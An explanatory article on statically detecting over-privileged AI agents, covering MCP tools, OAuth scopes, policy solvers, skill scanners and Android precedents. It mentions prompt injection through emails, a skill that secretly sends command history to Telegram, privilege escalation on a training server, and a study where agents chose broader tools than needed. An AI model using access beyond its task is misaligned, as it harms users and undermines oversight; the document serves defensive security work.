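# Detecting excessive tool permissions in AI agent configurations before deployment

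## What is an AI agent allowed to do, and when is that too much?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action and other software carries it out. The model itself produces only text. To read a mailbox, change a database or run a command, it needs a tool, which is an operation that the surrounding program performs when the model's output calls for it. The tool usually needs a credential, which is a key, token or account that a service accepts as proof of the right to act. Whoever configures the agent determines what it can do by choosing its tools and credentials.

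People often give agents more access than they need, because connecting a whole mail account is quicker than working out which parts the agent will use, and reusing a working database login is easier than creating a new one. Security researchers call this excess permission, or over-privilege. If the model misreads a request, or an attacker hides an instruction in an email that the agent reads, the agent can use the extra access to do damage, such as deleting a record. It is therefore useful to find excess permissions before deployment, by inspecting the configuration without running the agent. In outline, this means listing everything the agent could do and removing everything it needs to do, but no configuration file contains either list in full.

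### From the model's choice to the service's action

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the usual standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of MCP's software kits recently passed 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the host is the application that contains the model, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code.

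According to the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, the host first requests a list of tools from each server. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs, and the host combines the lists from all its servers into a single registry for the model. During a conversation, the model selects a tool and fills in the arguments. The host routes the call to the right server, which either carries out the operation itself or uses a credential to have an outside service do it. The result is added to the conversation, where the model reads it and chooses its next step.

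The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own interpretation of the request. It recommends but does not require that a person be able to refuse a call. A server may also attach annotations about how a tool behaves, but client software must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A checker that relies on a label such as "read-only" is therefore trusting whoever wrote the server to have described the tool accurately.

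The credential is supplied separately. A developer using OpenAI's API gives the address of an MCP server and, if the server requires one, an access token. In OpenAI's Agents API, a vault can supply the credential that matches the server's address. The developer can also set a list of allowed tools, so that the model is given, say, one search function out of dozens, but the token still grants the same access as before.

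A token's power depends on its scopes, which are the operations and data it permits. Google writes each scope as a string that names the application, the kind of data and the level of access. Scopes do not always match what an agent's tools do, as some connectors show. A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and an outside service; in Mistral AI's *Connectors*, it is an MCP server that a developer has registered for use by a model. OpenAI has its own built-in connectors, which it has deprecated for models released after 1 September 2026 but still supports for older ones. The six tools in its Gmail connector can only search messages, fetch them or show the user's profile. For five of the six, OpenAI lists the scope gmail.modify, which by Google's description also permits composing and sending mail, although there is a narrower scope for viewing messages, gmail.readonly. Similarly,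 the calendar connector's tools search and read events, but their scope also permits editing events, according to Google's listing. For Outlook mail, by contrast, OpenAI lists Mail.Read, so the mismatch is not inherent to mailboxes.

Agents also acquire abilities from skills. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that holds a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and optionally scripts, reference documents and templates. The agent initially sees only the skill's name and description, then loads the instructions when a task seems to call for them and opens the other files as needed. An optional and still experimental field, allowed-tools, lists tools that are pre-approved for the skill to run; the specification's example lists the command-line programs git and jq and a tool for reading. Skills matter to a permission check because the allowed-tools field may widen what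 the agent does without asking, and a skill's instructions and scripts may use existing permissions in ways that the person configuring the agent didn't anticipate.

### Least privilege

Permissions beyond what a job requires are excessive under the principle of least privilege, which is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. It added that having fewer privileged programs means fewer unforeseen interactions among them and fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *least privilege*, extends the rule to "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that fits AI agents fairly well.

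The rule applies almost unchanged to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the typical failure described in the protocol's security guidance, an attacker steals a token with scopes such as db:* or admin:*, where the asterisk stands for every operation, and can then reach data unrelated to the tool the token leaked from. The guidance recommends starting with a few scopes for low-risk reading and requesting more when an operation first needs them. But it also has a client request every scope the server publishes if the server's opening challenge names none, because a general-purpose client seldom knows enough to choose. An agent can therefore end up with every published scope even though nobody chose them individually.

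Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of their principles as a symptom of potential trouble that called for careful review but might prove unimportant. Warnings from a permission checker should probably be read the same way, partly because a narrower permission sometimes doesn't exist. For example, Google lists no Gmail scope for managing drafts alone. The scope gmail.compose covers both drafting and sending, so an agent that only needs to write drafts will have a credential that also lets it send them.

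### A support agent with seven tools

Consider an invented customer-support agent, the example used from here on. Its stated purpose is to read support tickets, read orders and draft replies. It holds these tools:

| Tool | What a call does | In the stated purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| ticket_read | Opens a support ticket | Yes |
| ticket_delete | Deletes a ticket | No |
| order_read | Looks up an order in the database | Yes |
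| mail_draft | Saves a draft reply | Yes |
| mail_send | Sends an email | No |
| web_fetch | Retrieves a page from the web | No |
| shell | Runs a command on the host computer | No |

Judging by their names, three tools match the job and four exceed it. If an administrator deleted only those four, the agent would still have too much access, because the database account behind order_read can also change orders and export customer records. Neither ability is clear from the tool's name. OpenAI's Gmail connector, a real product, is set up the same way.

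Each permission in the configuration is a grant, whether or not the agent uses it. The agent's effective authority is what it could do with its tools, credentials and surroundings combined, which can be more or less than the grants suggest. If order_read only ever runs one fixed query, the agent cannot change an order through it, even if the account allows changes. But if a command run through shell could read the account's password, the agent could log in to the database directly and bypass the fixed query. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same problem with human users. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X, they wrote, one should check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara may change the record of who has access, then whether O'Hara may change who may change that record, and so on.

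### Three standards of excess

An agent's permissions are excessive when they go beyond what it needs, but need is hard to define because "the job" in the principle of least privilege is ambiguous for an agent. A permission is excessive by the standard of use if the agent never exercises it, by the standard of purpose if the agent's stated function does not require it, and by the standard of the task if the current request does not require it, even if an earlier request did.

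If the support agent looked up an order for 300 of its last 1,000 tickets, its permission to read orders is justified by both use and purpose, since reading orders is part of its stated function. But the same permission is excessive while the agent handles a ticket asking how to reset a password, because that task doesn't require reading an order. A permission can also be justified by use but not by purpose. If the agent has started sending its replies instead of leaving them as drafts, the logs will show heavy use of mail_send, so a search for unused permissions won't flag it, even though the tool was never part of the agent's purpose.

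Each standard also needs its own evidence. Judging permissions by use requires a usage history, which a new agent does not have. An analyst can search an ordinary program's code for calls that would exercise a permission, but the model generates an agent's calls at run time, so the code may not show whether the agent will ever call mail_send. Judging permissions by purpose requires a written statement, and the result depends on its wording. "Handles customer support" would arguably justify sending mail, and perhaps deleting duplicate tickets, while "reads tickets, reads orders and drafts replies" justifies neither. Judging permissions by task requires knowing the request, and until it arrives a checker can only guess at likely ones.

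*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the task standard and counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or can succeed without it. Its example is a skill named repo-assistant, which analyses a code repository. One user asks for an analysis that includes the surrounding computer environment and wants the report synchronised to a configured address, so the request covers gathering local details and transmitting the report. Another user wants only a local summary of risky recent changes, so the same two actions exceed the task. The excess matters because the local details can include files with secret keys.

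Wu and colleagues describe a simpler case, a real skill called deep-work. Its declared purpose is to track work sessions locally and chart them, but its instructions also have the agent send the report to an outside Telegram recipient and collect command history for transmission. A reader can see the problem by comparing the instructions with the description. That comparison is not enough for repo-assistant, because synchronising a report is a legitimate function that some users want and others do not.

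If every task falls within the agent's purpose, a permission that goes beyond the purpose is not needed for any task. Checking permissions against the purpose therefore raises fewer warnings than checking them against each task, and an administrator can often resolve those warnings by removing the permission permanently. This makes purpose the natural standard before deployment. A permission can also exceed what a single task needs, but removing order_read because some tickets do not need it would break the agent for those that do.

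An agent can also hold an excessive permission without using it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested when agents use broader tools than they need. They gave agents six simulated tools, three narrow and three broad, each sufficient for the task, and made the narrow ones return temporary errors such as dropped connections. For instance, an agent could answer a question about the user's calendar with a tool that reads the calendar or one that searches the whole workspace, including email and files. Six of the eleven models used a broader tool in more than 30% of the 544 scenarios while an adequate narrow one remained available. Three stayed below 10%, and newer models have since overtaken all eleven. The results suggest that administrators should not rely on a model to leave excess permissions unused. They do not show that any configuration was over-privileged,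 because the researchers had authorised every tool.

### Static checks, dynamic tests and their accuracy

A static check inspects configuration, code, descriptions or credential policies without running the agent. For the support agent, this could mean comparing the seven tools with the stated purpose, reading the source code of order_read, and looking up which operations the database account permits. Requesting the tool list from a live MCP server is also static, because no tool runs. A dynamic test runs the agent or its tools and observes what they do. For example, a tester could give the support agent a hundred sample tickets on a copy of the shop's systems and record every tool call.

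Either method will flag some harmless permissions and miss some excessive ones. Suppose a checker examines 200 permissions across many agents, and careful reviewers have judged 40 of them excessive and 160 harmless.

| | Excessive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker warns | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Checker gives no warning | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of real cases that the checker finds, 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the checker wrongly flags, 20 of 160, or 12.5%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of warnings that are wrong (one minus precision), which is 20 of 50, or 40%. Some studies combine precision and recall into a single score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 67% here.

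The distinction matters because precision depends on how common excessive permissions are. If the 40 excessive permissions were among 960 harmless ones instead of 160, a checker with the same recall and false-positive rate would still find 30 of them, but it would raise 120 false alarms, and precision would drop from 60% to 20%. In general, precision equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of permissions that are excessive, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. A precision figure from a test set therefore holds only for collections with a similar share of excessive permissions.

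A checker's score also depends on the unit counted and on the standard of excess that reviewers use to decide the right answers. If a checker flags six of an agent's permissions and only one is excessive, its precision is one in six when counting permissions, but the result is a correct detection when counting agents. If the support agent's current task is only to count open tickets, a warning about mail_draft is correct when judged against that task but a false alarm when judged against the agent's purpose.

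## How does a checker find excess permissions without running the agent?

A static check for excess permissions is a subtraction between two sets of operations. Call the agent's effective authority A and its need N. The excess E is every operation that belongs to A but not to N:

E = A − N

To find excess permissions, a checker lists the agent's tools and connectors, resolves each credential to the operations it permits, and adds any operations the agent's environment makes possible. This gives A, the set of operations the agent can perform. The checker then estimates N, the set of operations the agent needs, subtracts it from A, and ranks what remains by the harm it could do. Nearly all the work and nearly all the error are in building the two sets. If an operation is missing from A, the checker cannot report it as excess, and if a needed operation is missing from N, the result is a false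 alarm. Computing N − A is also useful, because an operation that the agent needs but apparently cannot perform often means that the checker has overlooked a tool.

### Building the list of what the agent can do

A checker starts with configuration files, which tend to be in known places. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a study from the identity company Okta, gives the locations for three popular applications. Claude Desktop reads its MCP servers from claude_desktop_config.json, Cursor from mcp.json, and Visual Studio Code from settings.json. Cursor also accepts a file inside a project's folder, so a checker that looks only in the user's home directory will miss servers enabled for a single project.

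For a local server, the configuration file usually holds the command that starts the server and any credentials it requires, but not a list of its tools. To get that list, the checker has to start the server and request it, read the server's code, or use a list saved earlier.

If an agent's credential is an OAuth token, a published table may be enough to determine what it permits. OAuth is the usual standard for giving software limited access to a user's account. Google lists the scopes that authorise each method of its programming interfaces. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, collected these lists for 517 interfaces with 23,852 methods and inverted them, so that each scope s has a set M(s) of the operations it authorises. The "authority footprint" of several scopes held together is the union of their sets. Xu did the same for Microsoft Graph, the interface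 to Microsoft's mail, files and directory services, so a checker can look up the operations a scope authorises for either vendor.

Passwords and API keys come with no such table. A key is an arbitrary string, so a checker has to query the service that issued it, or ask an administrator, to find out what it permits. Among the third-party plugins published for Microsoft Security Copilot, Winterford and colleagues found that 75% supported API keys, 20% a username and password, and only 5% OAuth. The sample covers one product in mid-2025, but a checker that works from files alone will presumably often have to record a credential's scope as unknown. A configuration can also contain several credentials for one service. A community-built server for Atlassian, which makes workplace software, uses a password if there is one, then an access token, and OAuth only if it has neither. If the configuration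 contains OAuth credentials alongside either of the others, a checker that looked up the OAuth scopes would report permissions that the server does not use.

A tool with fixed code adds to A only the operations that its code attempts and its credential permits. If the agent can read the credential, A includes all of M(s).

The environment determines which of these cases applies. Winterford and colleagues examined the default configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Visual Studio Code and found that any user of the machine could read them, including any keys stored in plain text. A tool that runs commands could read them too. Running the server in a container does not necessarily help, because the container must still receive the keys in some form.

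An agent's surroundings also include other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) treats an agent's authority as including the actions of every other agent it can significantly influence, whether by writing something the other agent reads or by communicating with it directly. An agent might have no access to payroll data but be able to approve another agent's request for it, and a review of each agent's own permissions could miss this. Parisel intends the method as a conservative screen, since being able to influence another agent doesn't mean that agent would comply. The result is an upper limit on A, which is probably loose in a company where many agents share the same documents.

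### The support agent, worked through

For the customer-support agent, suppose that order_read runs only one fixed query and that shell can read the file containing the database password.

| Stage of the check | Operations added | Named operations in A | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The seven tools | 7 | 4 |
| Database credential, used only through order_read | None | 7 | 4 |
| Surroundings: shell can read the credential | Change orders, export customer records | 9 | 6 |

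The agent needs three of its seven tools, so ticket_delete, mail_send, web_fetch and shell are excess based on the tool list alone. The database account's two extra rights count only because shell provides a way around the fixed query. Including them, six of the nine named operations are excess.

Six is a lower bound because the shell can also run any program its account may run, contact any address the network allows, and read any other credential it can reach, such as the token behind mail_draft. No list of named operations can cover all of this, so a checker should report shell as open-ended rather than as one item among six.

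If the administrator removes only shell, the named excess falls from six to three, and the database account keeps two rights that the agent can no longer use. Those rights are still worth reporting because a later change to order_read, or a flaw that lets a caller alter its query, would make them usable again. A good report would list what the credential permits separately from what the agent can currently do with it.

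The last step is to rank the excess permissions. Shell belongs at the top because it is open-ended and the two database operations depend on it. Exporting customer records probably comes next, since nobody can recall a leaked list, whereas a backup might restore a deleted ticket. `web_fetch` looks mild by itself, but Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* classifies tools by how they might combine in an attack, including whether they can send private data out.

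An administrator with hundreds of findings will want a numerical scale, but the existing ones are crude. Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. Xu found two level 4 permissions that are each enough to list and create OAuth permission grants, but one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where the service accepts requests) and the other reaches 11. Counting what each grant allows doesn't settle the ranking either. Xu compared pairs of minimal grants in which neither permits everything the other does. The four measures were the number of operations, the number of operations that write data, the number of services reached, and the amount of administrative power. For 28.7% of the Google pairs, two of the measures ranked the grants in opposite orders. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters most, and users can't see that decision in a single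 risk score.

### What each source reveals and hides

No single source contains the whole of A, and none of the four in this table establishes N.

| Source | What a checker can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Servers, start commands, lists of allowed tools, stored credentials | The tools behind each server, and what each credential permits |
| Tool descriptions | Names, inputs and claimed effects | What the code actually does, and with which account |
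| Server code | Calls that touch files, the network or other programs | Values known only at run time, and which tools the model will call |
| Credential policies | Operations and data that the service would allow | Whether any tool can use them |

Tool descriptions are the easiest evidence to collect but also the weakest, because the server's author writes them. Code is better evidence of what a tool does, and checkers analyse it in several ways.

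Keyword matching is the simplest method. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that uses a set of rules to match words and text patterns. One rule matches subprocess.run, the Python call that starts another program, and another matches a call that opens a file for writing. Each match counts as evidence of a capability, such as command_exec or file_write. The program weights the capabilities by severity and confidence and adds them up into a risk score. The method is quick and easy to extend, but it also matches harmless code that contains a risky word, and it misses indirect calls, such as those where the code assembles a function's name from two pieces of text.

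However, a capability is not necessarily excessive. In one scenario from Huang and colleagues, a developer writes a server called financial-tools to read local reports, and the checker flags file_read as high risk even though reading files is the server's whole purpose. The accompanying recommendation to restrict which folder the server can reach is sensible, but it comes from a general rule about file access, not from comparing the server's permissions with what it needs.

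Syntax-tree matching is more exact. A parser turns the code into a tree that separates calls, arguments and comments, so a comment that mentions subprocess.run doesn't count as a call. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) parsed the Python, JavaScript and Java code of 2,562 MCP servers and compared the calls with a list of sensitive functions. Where a file would not parse, they fell back on text patterns. They found network calls in 1,438 servers (56%), system calls such as starting a process in 1,237 (48%), file access in 613 and direct memory access in 25. They count these as threats, but many are surely legitimate. A server that looks up the weather, for example, needs the network. Their program also skips third-party packages, so if a server calls a library function that starts a process internally, the scan will miss it unless that function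 is on the list.

Neither kind of matching can determine whether a description fits the code, so some checkers have a language model read both. The model can detect that a tool described as searching local documents also uploads them, even if no rule covers that combination. But its answers may vary between runs, and the text it reads may contain instructions meant to mislead it. Wu and colleagues therefore use the model in SkillScope only for the steps that depend on meaning, and use program analysis and test runs for the rest.

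### Comparing cloud policies by logic

Credential policies permit a stronger method because cloud providers' policy languages have exact meanings. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a policy is a list of statements, each allowing or denying certain users certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a program that turns policies into logical formulas and determines which of two policies permits more.

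The Zelkova paper uses a university course as its example. Policy X lets students read Exam.pdf and lets teaching assistants read both Exam.pdf and Answer.pdf. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read Answer.pdf. Zelkova describes any request with three variables: the person (p), the action (a) and the file (r). Policy X becomes a formula that is true for exactly the requests X allows. Policy Y becomes Y0 ∧ ¬Y1, where Y0 covers everything the allow statement matches and Y1 covers everything the deny statement matches.

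Zelkova then passes the formulas to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. No request satisfies X without also satisfying Y, so Y permits at least as much as X. Many requests satisfy Y but not X. For example, Y lets both students and strangers read ClassRoster.pdf. Strangers can also read Answer.pdf, because the deny statement applies only to students. The folder is public, although someone skimming the two statements could easily believe that Y protects the answers.

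As before, the checker subtracts the permissions the agent needs from those it has. Let A be the policy attached to the agent's credential and N a reference policy that permits only what the agent needs. A request that A allows but N does not is an excess permission. If the solver proves that no such request exists, E is empty for that policy. The proof covers every possible request, which would be impossible to do by listing requests when policies contain wildcards that match any text.

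Searching a policy's text for suspicious patterns is less reliable than using a solver. Backes and colleagues compare two almost identical message queue policies that both appear to accept messages only from a source named mytopic. One of them uses an operator, ForAllValues, whose condition also holds when a request has no source, so anybody can send to the queue. A search for missing conditions would pass both policies, while Zelkova flags the one that is open to anybody. Such questions can be extremely hard to solve in theory, but Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen ones within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the policy contains something it cannot handle.

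Amazon offers this method to customers through IAM Access Analyzer. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, a developer can test a policy before attaching it by comparing it with a reference policy, listing actions and resources it must not allow, or checking for public access. If the analysis cannot reach an answer, which is rare, the check fails. Errors are therefore more likely to be false alarms than missed permissions, and a pass is strong evidence that the policy does not grant the access in question. If AWS policies governed the support agent's order database, the administrator could reliably check, without running the agent, whether its credential allows exporting customer records.

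The answer would still cover only the policies submitted. AWS notes that the checks cannot determine, for example, whether an account belongs to a particular organisation. They also would not show that a shell on the support agent's host can read the credential. Some ways of gaining greater privileges involve several services, and finding them requires analysing how resources relate to one another, as *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* points out.

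A comparison also requires a reference policy, which somebody has to write. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the method behind IAM Access Analyzer, which avoids this by summarising a policy as a short list of statements about who has access to a resource. The administrator reads the list and objects to anything that looks wrong. This is easier than specifying in advance what access is needed, but the administrator still has to judge the need.

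### Two current scanners

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* is an open-source scanner for skills. Four of its rules compare the permissions a skill declares with the capabilities found in its code. Code that uses an undeclared capability is a high-severity finding. A wildcard in the declaration is medium severity, as is a missing declaration when the code has detectable capabilities. A declared permission with no matching code is low severity.

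Only the low-severity rule looks for unused permissions. A low finding adds 5 points to a skill's risk score, and SkillSpector labels any score up to 20 "SAFE", so a skill without scripts could have four unused permissions and still pass if nothing else were wrong. The low rating is defensible because a skill may consist mostly of written instructions. The agent then uses the permission by following them, so the absence of matching code proves little. But the ratings are better suited to finding skills that do more than they declare than to finding skills with permissions they don't need.

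SkillSpector also searches code for dangerous calls and traces how data moves through it, a technique known as taint tracking. If a script reads a password from the computer's settings and later includes it in a network request, SkillSpector reports a critical finding. According to NVIDIA's current documentation, *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, the scanner checks for 68 patterns in 17 categories. In an optional second stage, a language model compares a skill's claims with its code. The scanner cannot read compiled or encrypted code or text in images. For an undeclared capability, NVIDIA recommends either updating the permissions or removing the behaviour. Updating the permissions makes the declaration accurate and clears the warning but does not reduce what the skill can do.

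Snyk's *Agent Scan* searches a whole machine for installed agents, MCP servers and skills, then examines them for threats such as hidden instructions in tool descriptions. To get the descriptions from a local server, it must start the server by running whatever command the configuration file contains. The scan still counts as static, but a malicious server could do damage as it starts. Snyk therefore recommends scanning untrusted configurations inside a sandbox, and the program prompts the user for consent before starting each server. An automated pipeline has no user to give consent, so it must use the `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers` option. The scan also sends skills, tool names and descriptions to Snyk's service, which some organisations may not allow.

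According to their documentation, neither scanner checks what a stored credential permits. On the support agent, they might well warn about shell access, but they would miss the right to export customer records, because it appears only in the database account's settings, which they do not read. An administrator would have to combine such a scanner with a policy check and then specify the agent's purpose.

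### Where the estimate of need comes from

A checker can find excess permissions in an ordinary app by examining which ones its code can use. If no path through the code uses the camera, the app doesn't need camera permission. This method doesn't work for an agent, because the agent's code forwards whatever call the model produces, which makes every tool in the registry reachable. The checker would treat every permission the agent has as needed and never report an excess.

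The estimate must therefore come from a stated purpose, a set of tasks or records of use. A person can turn the support agent's purpose into a list of operations in a minute, but a company with thousands of agents would probably want a language model to do it. In an experiment by Xu, six leading models chose among permission grants that were all sufficient for a task, some minimal and some larger than necessary. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four measures of risk. Because the models had a list of sufficient grants to choose from, the result is little evidence that they could work out an agent's needs from a sentence about its purpose.

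When the checker works from a set of tasks, N is the union of the permissions each task requires, so an incomplete set can leave out permissions the agent needs. Suppose 2% of support tickets require a particular operation. A random sample of 100 tickets has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of including none of them, in which case the checker will flag a permission that the agent needs. With 300 tickets, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Rare operations are the most likely to be missing from the sample, even important ones such as a refund after a fraud. For Microsoft and Google services, Xu built tasks from the vendors' own groupings of resources, because there is no public record of how often deployed agents face each kind of task.

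SkillScope, by Wu and colleagues, extracts actions that might be excessive from a skill's instructions and scripts, then tests each one against concrete user requests. Some of these tests run the skill, so the method starts as a static check and ends as a dynamic one. Running the skill seems hard to avoid when checking whether a particular request could succeed without a particular action.

If an agent is already in service, its usage records are the most concrete evidence of excess permissions. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes reports that list the permissions a role has not used within a chosen period.

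Even when the task is certain, there may be no single smallest permission for it. Services grant access in bundles, and two bundles can each be sufficient without either containing the other. Xu gives the example of reading a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One sufficient scope, bigquery, covers 286 methods in 10 services and allows changes to data. Another, cloud-platform.read-only, covers 565 methods in 27 services but allows only reading. Which is smaller depends on whether the administrator worries more about damage or disclosure. Several such minimal grants existed for between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Microsoft Graph tasks, depending on the type of authorisation, and for 3.2% of the Google tasks built from resource groupings. The rates for real agents may differ. In such cases, a checker that recommends one scope as "the minimum" is making a choice that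 the administrator should see.

Permissions can also be too coarse to express what a task needs. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) observes that OAuth scopes attach to kinds of operation, not to the particular operation and data that a task implies. For example, the support agent needs to read only the order that a ticket concerns, but its permission covers every order in the shop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at several levels: which tools an agent has, whether the current step requires one, what arguments it passes, how much data comes back, and what authority it hands to a sub-agent. A check before deployment can examine the tool list thoroughly and can sometimes verify a fixed limit on arguments, such as a database rule that excludes closed accounts, but it cannot determine which order the next ticket will be about.

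### Remote servers and tools that appear during a session

Many MCP servers run on a vendor's machines, where a customer's checker cannot read the code. Cisco's *MCP Scanner* can analyse source code when it is available, and can also scan a live remote server or a saved list of tools. Without the source, Cisco directs users to its other methods: text patterns, a language model acting as judge, and a Cisco analysis service. These can catch a suspicious description but cannot establish that a tool with an innocent description does nothing beyond it.

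The credential gives a firmer limit. The hidden code cannot do more with the user's token than the token permits, so a checker can set A to everything in the token's scope. This limit is often loose. In the remote servers that Winterford and colleagues assessed in 2025, the agent received the same access as the user who authorised it. An administrator of Atlassian's server, for instance, could not let agents edit wiki pages while forbidding them to modify Jira tickets. The limit also fails if the server holds its own credentials, which the customer cannot inspect.

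Some servers change their tool list while the agent is working. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes a deliberately vulnerable MCP server that the security firm built for training. The server has four permission levels, each with its own tools. A user who has not logged in sees only a few tools, but calling one of them in the right way grants authenticated access, which reveals more. A checker that connects without logging in would receive the shortest list and might report that the agent has fewer permissions than it can actually obtain.

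A checker can partly correct for this by requesting the list once for each role, with that role's credentials. Cisco's scanner accepts an access token for remote servers, so a team could run it once with each role's token and compare the results. If the source code is available, the checker can also search it for the calls that register tools. Each role should have its own A, because a merged list would attribute administrator-only tools to an ordinary support session. But if one role's tools can unlock another's, the first role's A should include both sets.

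Bishop Fox recommends registering tools by session and role so that each session has fewer tools to misuse. A server that follows this advice can be harder to check in advance than one that exposes all its tools at once. If the checker can neither log in under each role nor read the code, it should record the server's tools as unknown rather than report a pass because it found nothing.

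## How well did static checks find unneeded permissions in phone and smart-home apps?

Phone apps are easier to check than agents. An Android app lists the permissions it wants in its manifest file, and its own code fixes most of what it will do, so a checker can estimate both A and N from the app itself. In 2011, anyone installing an app had to accept the whole list or cancel, so it was up to developers to request only what they needed. To see whether they did, Felt, Chin and colleagues built a checker called Stowaway and ran it on 940 apps (*Android Permissions Demystified*, 2011). In a sample that the researchers reviewed by hand, 93% of its warnings were correct.

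### Mapping operations to permissions

Felt and colleagues studied Android 2.2, which had 134 permissions. To work out which of them an app needed, they first had to know which permission each operation required. Android's documentation gave this for only 78 methods (named operations that an app's code can call), so they found out by experiment.

The researchers first modified Android to log every permission check. Then they used Randoop, a program that calls methods in random sequences and reuses the results of some calls as inputs to others. It ran 60% of the methods. Many of the rest needed a particular argument or an earlier call, so the researchers wrote a second test generator whose output a person could edit. Together the two covered 85% of the interface's 16,732 methods, and nearly all the methods in classes where at least one permission check was found. Finally, they checked whether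 each entry was right by testing that the call failed without the permission and succeeded with it.

The finished map had 1,259 methods that require a permission, about sixteen times as many as the documentation listed, and it revealed six errors in the documentation. Its coverage figure slightly overstates how much was tested, because a method counted as covered if it ran once without an error. The map could still miss a permission that Android requires only for certain arguments.

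Stowaway, the best-known static check of app permissions, relies on a map of Android methods to the permissions they require, which was built through dynamic testing. Its analysis of each app is static. It disassembles the app, lists the Android methods the code calls, and looks up each one in the map. Some permissions needed separate rules. For example, Stowaway assumes that an app needs permission to write to external storage if the text "sdcard" appears anywhere in it.

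The hard part was reflection, in which a program chooses at run time which method to call, often by passing the method's name as text. Stowaway traces this text a short distance through the code and can identify the method if the text is fixed, but not if it depends on something like the phone's settings.

Finally, Stowaway identifies excess permissions by taking those listed in the manifest and removing every one the app might need. When it cannot determine whether an app reads or changes a store of data such as the contacts list, it deliberately counts the permissions for both as needed. This reduces false alarms but misses some excess permissions.

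### What the hand review measured

Felt and colleagues picked 40 of the apps at random, and Stowaway flagged 18 of them with a total of 42 warnings. They read the code behind each warning, looking for an operation that Stowaway had missed, and wrote further tests where they doubted the map. They judged 39 warnings correct and 17 apps over-privileged.

All three false alarms came from gaps in the map. Two apps ran shell commands that need a permission, such as the command that reads the system log. The third displayed a web page that asked for the user's location. The researchers added these cases to the map before continuing.

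The researchers also ran 10 of the 18 flagged apps on their modified Android and used them by hand. The results matched the code review each time. This is useful support, but a manual session can show only that an app didn't use a permission on that occasion, not that it never does. Some of the other apps couldn't run properly because they relied on servers that had since moved or changed.

The precision is therefore 39 of 42 warnings, or 93%. With so few warnings, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 98%. Even that range assumes the warnings were independent, which they probably weren't, since several came from the same app.

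Felt and colleagues call the remaining 7% (3 of 42) a "false positive rate", but it is one minus precision, the share of warnings that were wrong. Calculating a false-positive rate would require the number of needed permissions in the 40 apps, which they do not report. They also did not measure recall. They reviewed only the warnings, not the 22 apps that passed, and they acknowledge that Stowaway could miss unneeded permissions because it treats data stores generously and counts calls in code that never runs.

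Without those two rates, nobody can calculate what Stowaway's precision would be among agents, where excess may be rarer or more common.

### When the code does not show which operation it calls

Stowaway then examined the other 900 apps and flagged 323 of them, or 36%. (The paper's breakdown by type of app, below, adds up to 316.)

| Apps | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 355 | 109 | 31% |
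| Reflection, with every target resolved or ruled out | 440 | 151 | 34% |
| Reflection, with some targets unresolved | 105 | 56 | 53% |

The 53% is a rate of warnings, some of which may be false. If an unresolved call uses a permission, Stowaway could wrongly report that permission as unneeded. But developers who use reflection in complicated ways might also make more mistakes with permissions. Felt and colleagues suspect that both are true. The hand review found no false alarms caused by reflection, but they found several when they looked at more apps.

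If these 105 apps were no more likely than the rest to have unneeded permissions, Stowaway should have flagged about 34 of them instead of 56. About 22 of the 56 flagged apps would then be false alarms, which is a rough upper limit. Precision for this group, counted by app, would be nearer 60% than 93%. The true figure is probably between the two.

Reflection was also common, appearing in 545 of the 900 apps. Stowaway resolved every reflection target in only 59% of those 545. The researchers reduced the unresolved group to 105 apps, partly by examining 21 popular software libraries by hand.

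### Why apps asked for too much

Among flagged apps whose reflective calls Stowaway could handle, 56% had only one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues take this as a sign that developers were trying to ask for the right permissions and getting it slightly wrong. That seems the natural reading, since a developer who didn't care would presumably have asked for many more.

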